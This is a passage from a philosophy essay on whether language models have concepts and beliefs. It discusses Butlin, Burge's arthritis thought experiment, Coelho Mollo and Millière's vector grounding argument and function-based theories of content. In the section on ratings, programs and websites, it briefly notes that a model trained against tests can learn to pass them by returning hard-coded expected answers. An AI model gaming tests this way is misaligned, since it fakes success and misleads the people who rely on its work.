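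Butlin also gives real examples. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, wrote books in English. Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, surely understands a sentence about somebody kicking a penalty. These examples are weaker than Mary's, because Keller could touch and smell things and Clark can see a football match, while a model trained on text has no senses. Butlin accepts that a chatbot's conception may differ from ours more than Keller's or Clark's, but replies that differences in conception don't generally prevent understanding.

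Differences in cognitive significance sometimes prevent people from understanding each other. In an example of Loar's, two people see the same man on the train every morning and are now watching him on television, without realising it is him. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other thinks she means the man on the train. They misunderstand each other even though both are thinking of the same man. Butlin thinks this happens mainly with words like "he", which a listener has to interpret. When someone mentions beech trees, we take her to mean beech trees, and Butlin sees no special reason why it would be different for a chatbot.

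The two halves of Butlin's argument may not be compatible. Greenberg (2000), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, argues that most leading theories of mental content assume that a thought involves a concept only if the thinker is disposed to do certain things, such as draw particular inferences. He thinks these theories therefore imply that a thinker must fully grasp a concept to have any attitudes involving it. On such a theory, Burge's patient would have no beliefs about arthritis, and Butlin couldn't excuse a chatbot's ignorance by comparing it to the patient's.

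A theory based on function may avoid this problem, because something can have a function and perform it badly. If developers build a chatbot to detect arthritis and it also reports arthritis in sore thighs, it is an arthritis detector that makes mistakes.

### Ratings, programs and websites

Most chatbots now begin as base models, so Butlin's comparison no longer separates two kinds of machine. But his definition of a proper function covers modification, and further training modifies the network, so a model could start with the function of continuing text and acquire another.

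Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a network's vectors can be about things beyond language. They give two conditions: a state must carry information about the thing, and a history such as evolution or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. The link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and think about it only because others have told them of it, and text written by people carries information about uranium in the same way. Adding a camera would not solve the problem by itself, because connecting a word to an image only connects one representation to another, and something still has to connect the image to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks the problem remains unsolved but agrees that the relevant link is to things in the world.

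For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human ratings. The network's immediate function is to predict the next token, but developers also instruct raters to reward truthful answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the chatbot the further function of producing true statements, so it fails at that function when it produces a false one.

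Raters, though, can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share a misconception, training will favour answers that repeat it. Butlin made this kind of point against GPT-3, and one could say that the chatbot represents what raters approve of. This objection may be too strong, since medical students learn about diseases from exams even though examiners also make mistakes. But students usually have other contact with the subject, and many care about it.

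Tasks with a checkable result depend less on anyone's opinion. When developers train a model by testing the programs it writes, success depends on what a computer does. A system that opens a file, changes it and runs the program again also has to deal with the results of its own actions. By Butlin's reasoning, it could represent files and errors, because it needs to keep track of them to succeed. Programs are made of symbols, but whether one crashes isn't a fact about which words usually follow which. The tests are still an imperfect standard, because a model can learn to pass some of them by writing a program that just returns the expected answers. In that case, training has favoured passing tests over solving the problem.

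Suppose developers train a system to order arthritis ointment on a copy of a pharmacy's website. The system succeeds if the right product appears in the order, and no real ointment or sore joint is involved. Its job therefore concerns orders and web pages, and it is less clear that its states could be about arthritis. Butlin argued that the medical chatbot can represent skin because its job involves skin. On a strict reading of that argument, the ordering system would have concepts of files and buttons but only words for things like ointment and arthritis.

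A more generous reading fits Burge better. People who learn the word "quark" from a book have no job that involves quarks, and Butlin quotes Millikan's remark that someone can have a concept "entirely through the medium of language". If training on programs and websites is enough to make a system a thinker with some concepts, it could perhaps acquire others from words, as we do. Butlin's argument would then require only one connection to something outside language, and recent systems have better connections than GPT-3 had.

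Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even text prediction may sometimes be enough. In a post about the published version of their paper, they point to networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. These networks can develop internal states that track the position on the board and affect which moves they predict, which supports the comparison with the bookmaker. But Coelho Mollo and Millière make the suggestion tentatively, and think it most plausible in domains that, unlike medicine, have strict formal rules.

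The abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) goes further and argues that a system's history doesn't matter to its function. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is the chatbot's function, whatever task it was trained on. Parts of the chatbot that help it do this also have functions, even if the engineers know nothing about those parts. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but they wanted durable concrete, so on this view the minerals had the function of forming them.

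On this view, even a base model could represent skin, as long as a hospital used it to assess patients. This is useful to researchers who look inside models, since they usually want to explain how models perform the tasks people use them for now. But it is hard to accept as an account of the model's own thoughts. A hospital's decision changes nothing in the network, and a person doesn't start thinking about skin because somebody has found a new use for her. Content that comes from users' intentions still looks like borrowed meaning, even when it is assigned to the model's internal states. Wheeler, who also appeals to what designers intend, accepts this consequence and calls the model's reference derivative.

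### One network in two communities

Burge's patient can be internally the same in both communities because the differences between the communities, such as what dictionaries and doctors say, haven't reached him, but they would reach a large language model. In the altered community, textbooks would describe arthritis of the thigh, drug companies would run trials on it, and patients would complain about it without anyone correcting them. Two models trained on the two communities' public text would therefore have different networks. If their concepts differed too, an internalist like Segal could explain this by what is inside them. Internalists accept that a community can shape a model's concepts in this way, as a teacher shapes a pupil's.

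Two communities could use "arthritis" differently and still produce the same training text if nearly every other word also differed in meaning, as in the story of English*, but that would take an enormous coincidence. More realistically, the difference could stay out of public text. Rheumatologists settle many doubtful cases in the clinic, by feeling a swollen hand or looking at a scan, and patients' records are private. Suppose the doctors in two communities disagree only about whether one rare condition of the tissue beside a joint counts as arthritis, and nobody has published anything on it. If Mrs Lee has that condition, identical networks could print "Mrs Lee has arthritis", and the sentence would be false in one community and true in the other. This is a case of Burge's kind, but a small one, because the contents differ only over a few patients whom nobody has written about.

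The small network trained only on casual complaints is as ignorant as Burge's patient, but hardly anyone would credit it with beliefs. An ordinary chatbot is a better candidate for having beliefs, but its training text includes the dictionary. Developers could get a capable model with the patient's kind of ignorance by training on the usual collection of text after removing medical writing and every remark that suggests where arthritis can occur. The remaining text might well be the same in both of Burge's communities. Such a model could write competently about history or software while knowing about arthritis only that it is painful and that people's grandmothers have it.

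If it has beliefs, Burge's argument applies to this model about as well as to the patient. Two networks with the same parameters would have different beliefs if the people who wrote their training text used "arthritis" differently. A theory of function would need more than the training rewards to reach this result. Suppose that developers in each community then trained the model to recognise arthritis, using only patients with inflamed joints. Every correct answer would fit both arthritis and tharthritis, the wider group that includes ailments of the thigh. Since the training rewards the same answers in both communities, it can't have selected for one and not the other. Social facts outside the network could settle the matter, either the developers' intention to use "arthritis" in their own community's sense or the word's meaning in the training text.

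An easier way to get identical networks is to copy one. A company might train a single model and sell it to hospitals in both communities. If deployment determines function, the two copies would represent different diseases from the day the hospitals installed them. But the copies have the same past, unlike Burge's two men, who learned the word in different places. The copies seem more like a patient who flew from one community to the other this morning and presumably still has the concept he left with.

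Differences in the physical world leave more room for factors outside a model to determine what its words mean, because text may not reveal those differences. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version of Twin Earth, people on both planets write about "water" before they know any chemistry. Their texts could be identical even though they are about two different liquids, and a network could not work out from any amount of this text which planet it came from. For social differences like the one over "arthritis", though, the more of people's writing a model trains on, the less remains for the community to determine from outside.

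### Representing without believing

Those who deny that models have beliefs can accept nearly all of this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens occur together. Training on programs makes that view harder to maintain, but it doesn't show that the resulting states are beliefs. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes make no difference in principle. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, mentions controllers that keep a machine running at a set level. Engineers also adjust these until they work, and nobody believes they have thoughts.

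Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their result achieves in that case. Their result at least gives a sense in which a state inside the network can be wrong. Similarly, cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges. A cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene, even though it doesn't believe there is an edge.

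Butlin's requirement that representations recombine rules out thermometers and single cells, though it may not be enough for belief. In Burge's example, the belief about the thigh clearly belongs to the patient. It frightens him, sends him to the doctor and disappears when she corrects him. A chatbot may agree with one user that arthritis affects the thigh while telling another that it doesn't, and it is less clear what would have the belief. If it is the network, these answers count against its having a belief on the subject, whereas a belief held by a single conversation would end with that conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about systems that combine a model with memory and tools, where the content could belong to the model, to one component or to the whole system.

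They also suggest that a model's internal states may have "alien" contents, since its training is so unlike a human life. It might track features of the world that help it predict text or earn rewards but match no human concept. Social externalism doesn't apply to states that correspond to no public word, but it does apply to a belief that a model expresses with "arthritis", if it has one. Suppose researchers found that the state behind the word also responded to descriptions of sore thighs. Segal would take this as a sign that the model had a concept of its own. Burge could say that the model was wrong about arthritis, as the patient was, but only if it had beliefs at all.
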